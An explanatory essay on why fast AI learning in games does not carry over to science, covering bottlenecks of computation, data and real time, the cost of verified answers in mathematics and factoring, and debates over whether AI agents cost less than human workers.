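Some recent models can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, so slow learning is no longer an up-to-date explanation for why success at games has not spread to science. It could by itself explain AlphaZero's case, because AlphaZero trained on 44 million games and nobody can run 44 million clinical trials.

The evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a best score of 7.78% on 9 July 2026, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6. By late November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

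ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, with about 500 members of the public. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of game levels, and about half as many per level on average. It tracked each game in its own compact notation, which recorded where objects were and how they affected one another. It scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only its written notes, but 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

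ARC Prize does not consider mastering the games proof of AGI, because they are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real problems. The games also respond immediately to every action. A model that learns quickly under these conditions might still progress slowly when a response takes a year or no available experiment can provide one.

### Taking the conditions away

The table shows how three scientific problems differ from chess.

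| Problem | Exact, cheap simulator | Short rules | Clear score | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protein structure | No | Yes, the laws of physics | Yes, where someone has measured the structure | For predictions, but not for measurements |
| Drug development | No | No | Only after long trials, with much random variation | No |
| Fundamental physics | Only for theories already proposed | Perhaps, but unknown | Only where experiments can reach | No |

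A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The laws behind the folding are known, but simulating it means recalculating the forces on every atom about every two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). A protein that folds in a millisecond therefore takes 500 billion steps to simulate. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so extra computers can speed up the work within a step but can't run the steps side by side. At a million steps a second, the simulation takes six days, or 16 years for a protein that takes a full second to fold.

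DeepMind's AlphaFold avoided the simulation by learning from measured structures. The 2020 version trained on about 170,000 of them from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. At the archive's rough estimate of $100,000 each, measuring them again would cost $17 billion. Training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, or less than 10²² FLOP even at the chips' full rated speed. That is probably no more computation than AlphaZero's chess training used. But AlphaZero generated its own data, while AlphaFold depended on decades of laboratory work. The archive held only seven structures when it opened in 1971, too few to train AlphaFold with any amount of computing power.

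Drug development also lacks short rules, because a drug can affect thousands of interacting processes in the body, many of them poorly understood. AI can already do some of the early work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude matched leading human experts at designing protein binders, which are molecules that attach to a chosen target. But a molecule that attaches to its target may not help a patient.

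Rentosertib, a drug developed with generative AI, is now going through that slower test. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced on 9 September that the first patient in a Phase III trial had received a dose. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, the company plans to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. Even if every patient had started on the first day, treatment would not end until September 2027.

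Trials of other drugs for the disease have run at a similar pace. AJMC (2024) describes a Phase III trial of nerandomilast that began in 2022, enrolled 1,177 patients and also measured its main result after 52 weeks, with the first results released in 2024. Ziritaxestat, another candidate, entered Phase III in November 2018, and its trials enrolled 1,306 patients before ending early in spring 2021. A failed attempt can therefore take more than two years, and AlphaZero could play about 100 billion games in that time.

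The rules of fundamental physics may be short, but the task is to find them. A simulator can show what a proposed theory predicts, but not whether nature follows it. Much of the calculation has become easier. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026), a former theoretical physicist, describes challenging AI companies to complete a calculation that seemed out of reach because it would take so much work. Claude completed it within about a month. The calculation concerned a simplified theory that physicists study for its mathematical structure, so it required no new measurements.

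Testing a theory of quantum gravity directly would be much harder. Physicists expect quantum gravity's effects to become strong at about 10¹⁵ times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator. A ring with the same magnets would have to be about 2,500 light-years around to reach this energy. There may be indirect evidence, for example in light from the early universe, but experimenters would still have to collect it.

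### Shortages of computation, data and time

These problems are slow for different reasons, and more computing power helps with some much more than others. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence: fundamental physics, real time, the manipulation of matter, observation, computational complexity and logic. They warn that such a list does not show whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible. It still helps us work out what a larger computer could change.

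**Computation** is the bottleneck when the answer follows from what people already know but takes too long to work out. More computing power helps directly, unless the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Even exponential limits usually describe the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues note that practical methods often do far better. For example, a salesman who wants the shortest route through 200 cities has about 2 × 10³⁷² routes to choose from, and no computer could check them all. Yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points, and proved it was the shortest, by ruling out enormous groups of routes at once. However, no amount of computing power can overcome some limits of logic, including the one that makes AIXI incomputable.

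**Data** are the limiting factor when the available observations fit several answers. Suppose patients' yearly loss of lung capacity has a standard deviation of 300 millilitres, and a drug reduces the average loss by 100 millilitres. A trial then needs about 140 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. If the drug reduces the loss by only 50 millilitres, each group needs about 560. A computer model that predicted half the variance from medical records would halve these numbers, but the trial would still need patients.

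A good reasoner can also choose better experiments. Suppose 1,024 theories are equally plausible and each experiment can rule out half of those remaining. Ten experiments would identify the right theory, whereas testing theories one at a time would take about 500 on average. If experiments give reliable yes-or-no results, no method can guarantee finding the right theory in fewer than ten.

**Real time** limits research when scientists know what to measure but have to wait for the result. Genewein and colleagues give living organisms, economies and the weather as examples of systems that may be too complex to simulate precisely. Laboratories can sometimes run experiments in parallel, and AI can shorten the preparation. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a way of connecting laboratory instruments to AI agents that cuts set-up from weeks or months to hours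 or minutes. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could speed up clinical trials by searching health records for suitable patients, though neither this nor faster set-up would shorten a 52-week treatment.

If a drug takes ten years to develop, with three spent on design and laboratory work and seven on trials, then making the design and laboratory work instantaneous would speed up development by a factor of only about 1.4. Better designs could save more time if they made fewer trials fail.

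### What could three frames of video settle?

People disagree about how serious the shortage of data would be for a very powerful reasoner. Yudkowsky argues that scientists extract only a tiny part of the information in their observations. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture of about 4.2 million bits, sent at one bit per second. A civilisation in which people as intelligent as Einstein are common studies the picture for ten years. After two more pictures, ten years apart, it has a good theory of the five-dimensional world they show. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

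titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, replied that the frames would not contain the necessary evidence. He illustrated his reply with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and revealed at the end that both were computer-generated. The software behind them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so a reasoner that deduced either one from the pictures would have been wrong about the world it was looking at.

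A picture helps to decide between two theories only if they give it different probabilities. If one theory makes the picture twice as probable as the other does, the picture provides one bit of evidence, however many bits of data it holds. A webcam frame of 640 × 480 pixels holds about 7.4 million bits, so three frames hold 22 million. Yudkowsky notes that each bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Three frames could therefore single out one theory among an astronomical number, but only if the theories gave those frames sufficiently different probabilities.

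Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and locates the apple with a typical error of 0.2 millimetres. The table gives rough figures for three pairs of theories. The last two rows assume a fall of one metre and no source of error except the camera.

| Rival theories | Difference in predicted position | Video needed |
|---|---|---|
| Steady speed or steady acceleration | 11 millimetres by the third frame | Three frames give about 350 bits |
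| A constant downward pull, or the pull of a distant planet's centre, which grows as the apple falls | At most 50 nanometres | At least 8 days for one bit |
| Newton's gravity or general relativity | About 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, much less than the width of a proton | More than 10¹⁶ years for one bit |

Three frames are therefore more than enough to show that the apple accelerates, but almost useless for finding out why. The second comparison would be much harder in real conditions than it looks in the table, because air resistance reduces the apple's acceleration by a percent or two near the end of the fall. That reduction is about 50,000 times the change in gravity over that metre.

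titotal also points out that a video of two falling apples would look like evidence against Newton, since they fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but in the half second of a fall each moves only about three trillionths of a metre towards the other. When Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the eighteenth century, he needed 160-kilogram balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

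Yudkowsky's claim could still be true in a narrow sense. Solomonoff's prior gives every computable theory some weight, so an ideal reasoner would have considered general relativity before the first frame. If general relativity took, for example, 100 more bits to describe than Newton's theory, it would start with 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight. Three frames would barely change that ratio, so the theory would hardly affect what the reasoner did. The real difference in bits depends on the language in which the reasoner writes its theories.

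*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, grants for the sake of argument that three pictures might contain enough information, but denies that any system could extract it quickly without prior knowledge. It argues that each conclusion has to build on earlier ones, much as a child learns to multiply before learning about exponents. A system can skip steps only if it already has the relevant knowledge, from training or from its designers. The post doesn't prove that the number of steps must be large, and admits that it might be small.

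One commenter objected that AlphaZero rediscovered centuries of chess theory in an afternoon, which seems neither slow nor narrow. The author replied that playing millions of games takes a lot of processing. Another commenter noted that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of data, so people can't be born knowing very much. The author found this surprising but suspected that turning DNA into a brain adds information and takes a lot of processing that may be hard to shortcut.

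The civilisation in Yudkowsky's story also has mathematics, physics and decades to think, and its theory remains incomplete until it gets access to the aliens' own physics papers, which report experiments. The story is therefore better support for the claim that clever readers could get more out of existing data than for the claim that they could do without experiments. AlphaFold is a real example of getting more out of existing data. The archive of known protein structures contained enough information to predict many new ones, but people had tried for decades to use it without coming close to AlphaFold's accuracy.

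### More hypotheses than tests

If testing limits science more than thinking does, faster thinking should leave scientists with more untested ideas. A recent survey suggests that this is happening. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists save an average of nearly seven hours a week by using AI and put most of that time back into research. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that about 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

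Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking the output. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The survey also did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, and having more hypotheses is not progress if they are bad.

The differences between fields fit the same explanation. In an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that computational fields can test an idea entirely on a computer. In physical fields, checking an AI's prediction means doing the experiment. Nearly a quarter of all participants named experiments or data collection as their main constraint, compared with almost a third in the physical sciences and engineering. About half said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which could make the extra hypotheses less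 valuable.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question research agents raise for policymakers and science funders is how to validate AI-generated ideas. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first, because computers can check many of their results automatically. Proof checkers give mathematics two of the advantages of chess, a clear score and unlimited retries, and AI has recently advanced much faster in mathematics than in medicine.

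## For which problems is an enormous computing bill worth paying?

A proof checker can pick out one correct proof among thousands of wrong ones at almost no cost, so a mathematician can use a system that nearly always fails. More generally, a large computing bill is worth paying if a cheap verifier can recognise the right answer and that answer is worth more than the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. Many valuable answers can't be checked cheaply, so they don't meet these conditions.

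### The price of one correct answer

Suppose each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, regardless of earlier attempts. Let N be the expected number of attempts up to the first success. The buyer always pays for one attempt and, with probability 1 − R, has to start again, so N = 1 + (1 − R) × N. This gives N = 1/R, so a correct answer costs C/R on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the cost-of-pass. It is infinite if R is zero, because no attempt can succeed.

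A more expensive attempt can reduce the cost-of-pass if it succeeds often enough. Erol and colleagues compared models from 2024 and early 2025, assuming that a human expert would take over wherever that was cheaper. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, a correct answer cost at least $10.67 with a lightweight model but $2.03 with o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering. Two popular ways of using extra computation, taking the most common of many answers and asking a model to revise its own work, rarely improved accuracy enough to justify their cost.

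A system that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, at $5 per attempt, has a cost-of-pass of $50,000. This is an average, and there is a 5% chance that 30,000 attempts, costing $150,000, all fail. The table shows how the result of 10,000 attempts depends on how the answers are checked.

| Method of checking | Cost of checking | Total cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, 1 cent per answer | $100 | $50,100 | One answer, known to be right |
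| Expert, $100 per answer | $1 million | $1.05 million | One answer, known to be right |
| Quick test that passes 1 in 1,000 wrong answers | $100 | $50,100 | 11 candidates, one of them right |
| None | $0 | $50,000 | 10,000 candidates, one of them right |

Without a verifier, the buyer can only pick an answer at random, which is right one time in 10,000. A single $5 attempt has the same chance, so the other $49,995 is wasted. Picking the most common answer doesn't help either, because some wrong answer will almost certainly appear more often than the right one.

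The buyer rarely knows R, which may be zero. Suppose each attempt costs $5, a solution is worth $1 million, and the buyer thinks it equally likely that the system succeeds once in 10,000 attempts or never. Every failure makes "never" more likely. After about 29,400 failures, the chance that the system can solve the problem has fallen to 5%. One more attempt then has an expected value of 5% × 1/10,000 × $1 million, or $5, which only covers its cost. The buyer should give up at that point, after spending about $147,000.

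### What more computation buys

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling, which means asking a model the same question many times. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer is right. On competition mathematics problems, the small model Llama-3-8B reached a coverage of 82.9% with 100 samples per problem and 98.44% with 10,000. The researchers also tried to pick the right answers without a verifier, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly. The extra 9,900 samples per problem produced right answers to many more problems, but a user relying on these methods would have found hardly any of them.

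Results were much better where software could check the answers. One model's success rate at fixing a set of faults in real programs rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. But Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of these problems gave inconsistent verdicts on the same solution. Some models, such as the Pythia family, solved none of a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each problem.

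Coverage often rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. One likely reason is that problems differ enormously in difficulty. Imagine 100 problems whose success rates per sample are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10 billion. Solving about ten more problems then takes ten times as many samples, and so about ten times as much computing. ARC Prize expected in 2024 that accuracy would keep rising this way as long as the search had an external verifier.

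Newer models can work on one attempt for much longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models from May 2025 to March 2026 with far larger token budgets than usual. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and they summarised their earlier work when it became too long. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the largest budget in common use. Its last column converts the gains to a common scale, assuming that each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same amount.

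| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks in a text terminal) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
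| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models, but the differences between benchmarks are large. At least with these methods, ten times as much computation helps in mathematics but barely improves medical advice.

McFadyen and colleagues also tested the effect of a minimal verifier by telling the models whether each answer was right. With this feedback, resubmitting answers raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points, compared with 9.3 points without it. On FrontierMath the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because the models could already test their ideas by running code.

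In online debates, some people expect a model given 100 times more inference compute to show what its successor can do. Others reply that no amount of inference would let a model as weak as GPT-2 solve competition problems, just as a person who has failed at a problem for 20 years will probably fail for another 20. McFadyen and colleagues' results give the second group some support. The two oldest models stopped improving on FrontierMath at smaller budgets than the later ones generally did. Newer models improved mainly by solving harder problems and solving them more reliably. They less consistently saved tokens on problems that older models could already solve.

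OpenAI (2026) measured how the chance of solving one famous problem depends on computation. The planar unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only barely faster than n. In May 2026, an OpenAI model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics disproved this with arrangements of points that have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. A mathematician then showed that δ can be 0.014. After checking the proof, OpenAI gave its models the problem again with varying amounts of inference compute and plotted how often they solved it.

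A buyer could use such a curve to decide how long each attempt should be. If a $10 attempt succeeds 1% of the time and a $100 attempt 20% of the time, longer attempts reduce the cost-of-pass from $1,000 to $500. If the $100 attempt succeeds only 5% of the time, longer attempts raise it to $2,000, so many short attempts are better. But OpenAI ran the test on a problem it knew its model could solve, so the curve doesn't show the odds of solving a typical open problem.

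Low odds of success also deter people more than they deter a company with computers, because a mathematician can lose years to a failed search, while the company loses some computing time. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that few mathematicians would have followed such a tedious path without any hint of success. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who contributed to a companion paper, said that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters".

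### What the mathematical results of 2026 cost

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guiding the work to the right analogous case, after which "Claude far outpaced me". His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

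The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No person could read that much carefully, but computers could check it easily. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

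We know of no disclosed figure for the computing cost of finding it. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains about this omission. The blogger had spent $1,300 on AI subscriptions and extra usage for a much smaller result, and guesses that Alpöge used at least 1,000 times as much computation. That guess implies a cost of at least $1.3 million at the same prices.

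More is known about the work that solved another famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that it can. The successful group had about 10,000 AI agents working at once. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started and used about 130 billion output tokens. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

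OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems they attempted, including several they did not solve. Willison (2026), a software developer, calculated that this many tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI may have paid a quite different amount to run its unreleased model.

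The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to this problem, which is less than the computing bill would have been at public prices. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The attempt made sense only if the company valued the result for other reasons, such as learning what its new model could do and showing it publicly.

Buyers can also spread a budget over many problems and keep whatever works. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made some progress on about 9% of them. As far as we know, OpenAI has not disclosed what the batch cost.

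In a smaller project, OpenAI generated solutions to ten other open problems, each at least a decade old, for about $2,000 in tokens, according to the newsletter The AI Architect. All ten passed Lean, a proof checker, which tests whether an argument is valid but not whether it is new. Two mathematicians recognised their own arguments in the solutions.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, for a few hundred dollars per proof, according to Daily AI Bites' *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves Decades-Old Math Problems*. If that price leaves out the failures, and all 353 attempts cost $300 each, then each solved problem cost nearly $12,000.

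### Factoring on idle machines

RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large prime numbers. The company behind RSA published a series of such products as challenges. Anyone can check a proposed answer with one multiplication.

The public record for factoring RSA numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020 and fell twice in September 2026. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes how Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's coding agent Devin, and how Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips (GPUs), and idle GPUs calculated the factors.

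A calculation that doesn't justify renting computers can still be worth running on idle ones, because an owner who has already paid for the chips and has no other use for them at the time pays only for the electricity. Spending on factoring also carries little risk, because a correct factoring program is practically certain to succeed if it runs for long enough. R is therefore close to 1, and the only difficulty is the size of C.

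The computation needed to factor a number grows quickly with the number's length. By the usual formula for the number field sieve, the standard method, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much computation as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes roughly 35 billion times as much. Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large GPU fleets, but idle GPUs would not be enough to factor a 2,048-bit number.

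### Answers that are found once

The improved factoring software is useful for every later number, but an attacker who wants to break 1,000 keys still has to pay for 1,000 factorisations, because the factors of one key don't help break another. The same distinction between reusable and single-use results would apply to most of a costly general learner's work.

A proof, an algorithm or a design needs to be found only once. If a search costs $10 million, that comes to $10 per use if people use the answer a million times and one cent if they use it a billion times. If the search finds a way to run a common calculation with 1% less computation, a company that spends $5 billion a year on that calculation saves $50 million a year and recovers the cost of the search in under three months. Genewein and colleagues include faster matrix multiplication and improved chip circuits among the results that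 AI can already produce, though only at a steep computing cost. Both need to be found only once, and engineers can test them before using them.

Proofs can also be reused. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop that translated the prime number theorem into Lean. The theorem is old, but researchers can use the intermediate results from its proof indefinitely, so each addition to the library of Lean proofs makes later proofs easier.

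A proof is less useful if nobody understands it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute is withholding its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. Other mathematicians can already rely on the theorem, but they can't yet freely use the proof's methods. Further computation may help with this. Five days after the original proof, a 76,000-line version appeared that was less than half a percent as long.

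Work that differs each time has no such economies of scale. Suppose a company receives a million customer questions a year, a good reply is worth $2, and the AI needs $5 of computing for each one. The company would lose $3 million a year, and more customers would increase the loss. Most diagnoses, legal advice and management decisions also need new computing each time, since each depends on the facts of a new case. Some of these cases can still justify the expense, but only if each is worth more than its own computing costs.

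An expensive learner can sometimes replace repeated work with a single search, as the learner that tried every program did. If the company spent $1 million having the learner write a program that answered the same questions for one cent each, it would gain about $990,000 in the first year and nearly $2 million in every year after that. This works only if the questions are regular enough for a cheap program to handle.

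### Is molecular design the same kind of search?

One participant in an online debate about inference compute argued that designing tiny machines out of molecules resembles the problems on which extra computation already works. The designer has acceptance criteria, a space of possible designs, and a model for choosing where to look first. If the comparison is right, a company could get such a design by paying a large enough computing bill, as OpenAI did to get a proof.

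Two of these three elements clearly exist. The space of possible molecules is enormous, and models trained on known proteins are good at suggesting promising ones, as Claude's success with protein binders shows. The difficulty is checking the acceptance criteria. Lean can decide whether a proof of a given statement is valid, but no program can reliably decide whether a molecule will do what its designer specified.

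An unreliable simulator can still save a lot of money if a reliable test comes afterwards. Suppose one design in 10,000 works, generating and simulating a design costs $5, and testing one in a laboratory costs $500. Testing all 10,000 in the laboratory would cost $5 million. If the simulator passes every good design and only one bad design in 1,000, about 11 remain for the laboratory, and the whole search costs about $55,500. Molecular design resembles the searches that have worked when the goal is a narrow one, such as attaching to a known protein, for which laboratory tests are fairly quick.

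But the simulator's errors matter more in a larger search. The designs with the best simulated scores include both good designs and the ones the simulator overrates most. As the number of candidates grows, a designer who keeps only the highest scores may select more and more overrated designs. Suwandi found a similar problem in agents that plan with a learned model. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness unless it contains a bug, which is why the Riemann proof was run through several independent checkers.

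The comparison is weakest for the molecular machines that the argument was about. Protein designers can measure their simulators' errors against a large archive of known structures, but nobody has built a general-purpose molecular machine of this kind, so there are no working examples to check a simulation against. A search could produce any number of designs that look right in simulation, and engineers would have to build and test them to learn how often the simulator was wrong. The buyer in the worked example would then have a quick test with an unknown error rate, and could not tell in advance whether 11 candidates or 11,000 would need testing for each one that worked.

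## When is an AI agent cheaper than a person?

Few tasks are worth as much as a famous proof, so for ordinary work a buyer compares the AI's price with a person's. The cost ratio is the cost of an AI's inference on a task divided by what a person would charge to do it. If an agent uses $6 of computation on a job for which an engineer would charge $120, the cost ratio is 5%. Researchers disagree about whether this ratio rises as agents take on longer tasks.

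Most of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Horizons grew from a few seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to a few hours by late 2025. These horizons don't account for cost, because METR lets each model keep working until more computation stops helping.

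### Dividing the budget by the horizon

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that part of this growth came from increasingly lavish spending. He compared the best results to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical. He calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon by the length of that horizon. If a model with a two-hour horizon costs $20 to run on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10.

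Ord took his figures from a METR chart that plots the horizon each model reaches against the money available per task. The human line is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The lowest human cost is $120 an hour. Each model's curve rises steeply and then flattens. On each curve, Ord marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

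The hourly costs varied widely. xAI's Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot but $13 at the start of its plateau. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is as much as an engineer costs. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, and it failed half the time.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that models may be impractically expensive when they first become able to do long tasks, so practical use would lag further behind METR's trend over time. He called the evidence moderate. The chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of an earlier one, o1, which may have made them look several times more expensive than they were.

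### What the successful runs cost

A critic who reanalysed METR's data on individual runs reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, the critic selected completed tasks close in length to the model's 50% horizon and calculated the median ratio of the model's cost to a person's. For frontier models the ratio was about 3%, or $3.60 for an hour of work that would cost $120 from a person. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

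The two methods give very different costs for GPT-5. When it succeeded on tasks of one to two hours, its median cost was $1.29. Under Ord's method, it needs a budget of more than $10 per task before its horizon reaches that range. For a 1.5-hour task, these figures work out to $0.86 an hour and at least $6.67 an hour.

The difference comes from how METR calculates a horizon. It fits a smooth curve to a model's success rate on tasks of all lengths and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Successes on very long tasks therefore raise the horizon even if the model does no better on shorter ones.

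Suppose a model attempts ten one-hour tasks, ten two-hour tasks and ten four-hour tasks. With a budget of $2 per task, it completes eight of the one-hour tasks, four of the two-hour tasks and none of the four-hour tasks, and the fitted horizon is 1.6 hours. With a budget of $12 per task, it completes the same tasks at the same cost, plus three of the four-hour tasks, and the horizon rises to 2 hours. Ord's method divides $12 by 2 hours and gives $6 an hour, even though each two-hour task the model solved cost at most $2, or $1 an hour.

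GPT-5's expensive successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours raised its horizon from about 2 hours to 3.5. The critic calculated that Ord's method overstated the median hourly cost of successful runs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Errors that large and uneven make a trend hard to detect. Ord's figure still helps a buyer who wants a model's full headline performance decide how high to set the spending limit.

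The critic also tested whether progress depended on growing budgets, by counting a run as a success only if it cost less than a fixed fraction of what a person would cost. Horizons since 2024 doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of that amount, or there was no limit. Some models could not meet the tightest limit, but enough recent ones did for the trend to continue.

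### How reliable is the 3% figure?

The critic acknowledged that models may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap for their length. Among successful runs, the ratio of AI to human cost falls as tasks get longer, probably because of this selection effect rather than greater efficiency. The critic therefore repeated the analysis at each model's 80% horizon, where most attempts succeed. The ratios remained well below 1 with no upward trend, although o1 and o1-preview were notably more expensive. Including failed runs raised the medians for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, but made little difference for most other models.

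These checks can't show what it would have cost to complete the tasks the models failed. The critic also had to estimate costs from total token counts and list prices, and METR had run the models with different supporting software, so the ratio's level is less certain than the lack of a trend.

The human completion times behind the ratio are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that METR treats them as exact, even where few people attempted a task or nobody completed it. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error of that size in the human times would put the cost ratio between 1.3% and 7%, so the agent would still cost far less than a person.

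As far as we know, Ord has not published a detailed answer to the critic. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of his essays, he described his evidence as weak and the trend as noisy. He still expected the growing use of inference compute to limit how widely companies could offer the best models and how many people could afford them. Another participant questioned the assumption that a task twice as long is worth twice as much. If long tasks are worth more per hour than short ones, a rising hourly cost would not necessarily make an agent a worse bargain.

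We think the critic is right about typical tasks within a model's horizon. Even if the true ratio of the agent's cost to a person's were ten times higher than estimated, a person would still cost more than three times as much as the agent.

### Longer tasks or a larger share of the wage

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that an AI's bill can rise because it does larger tasks or because it uses more computation for each hour of human work it replaces. If a model moves from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take eight, and uses eight times as much computation, its bill rises eightfold, but its cost relative to a person's stays the same. If it uses 64 times as much, its relative cost rises eightfold. Only this second kind of growth would eventually make agents more expensive than people.

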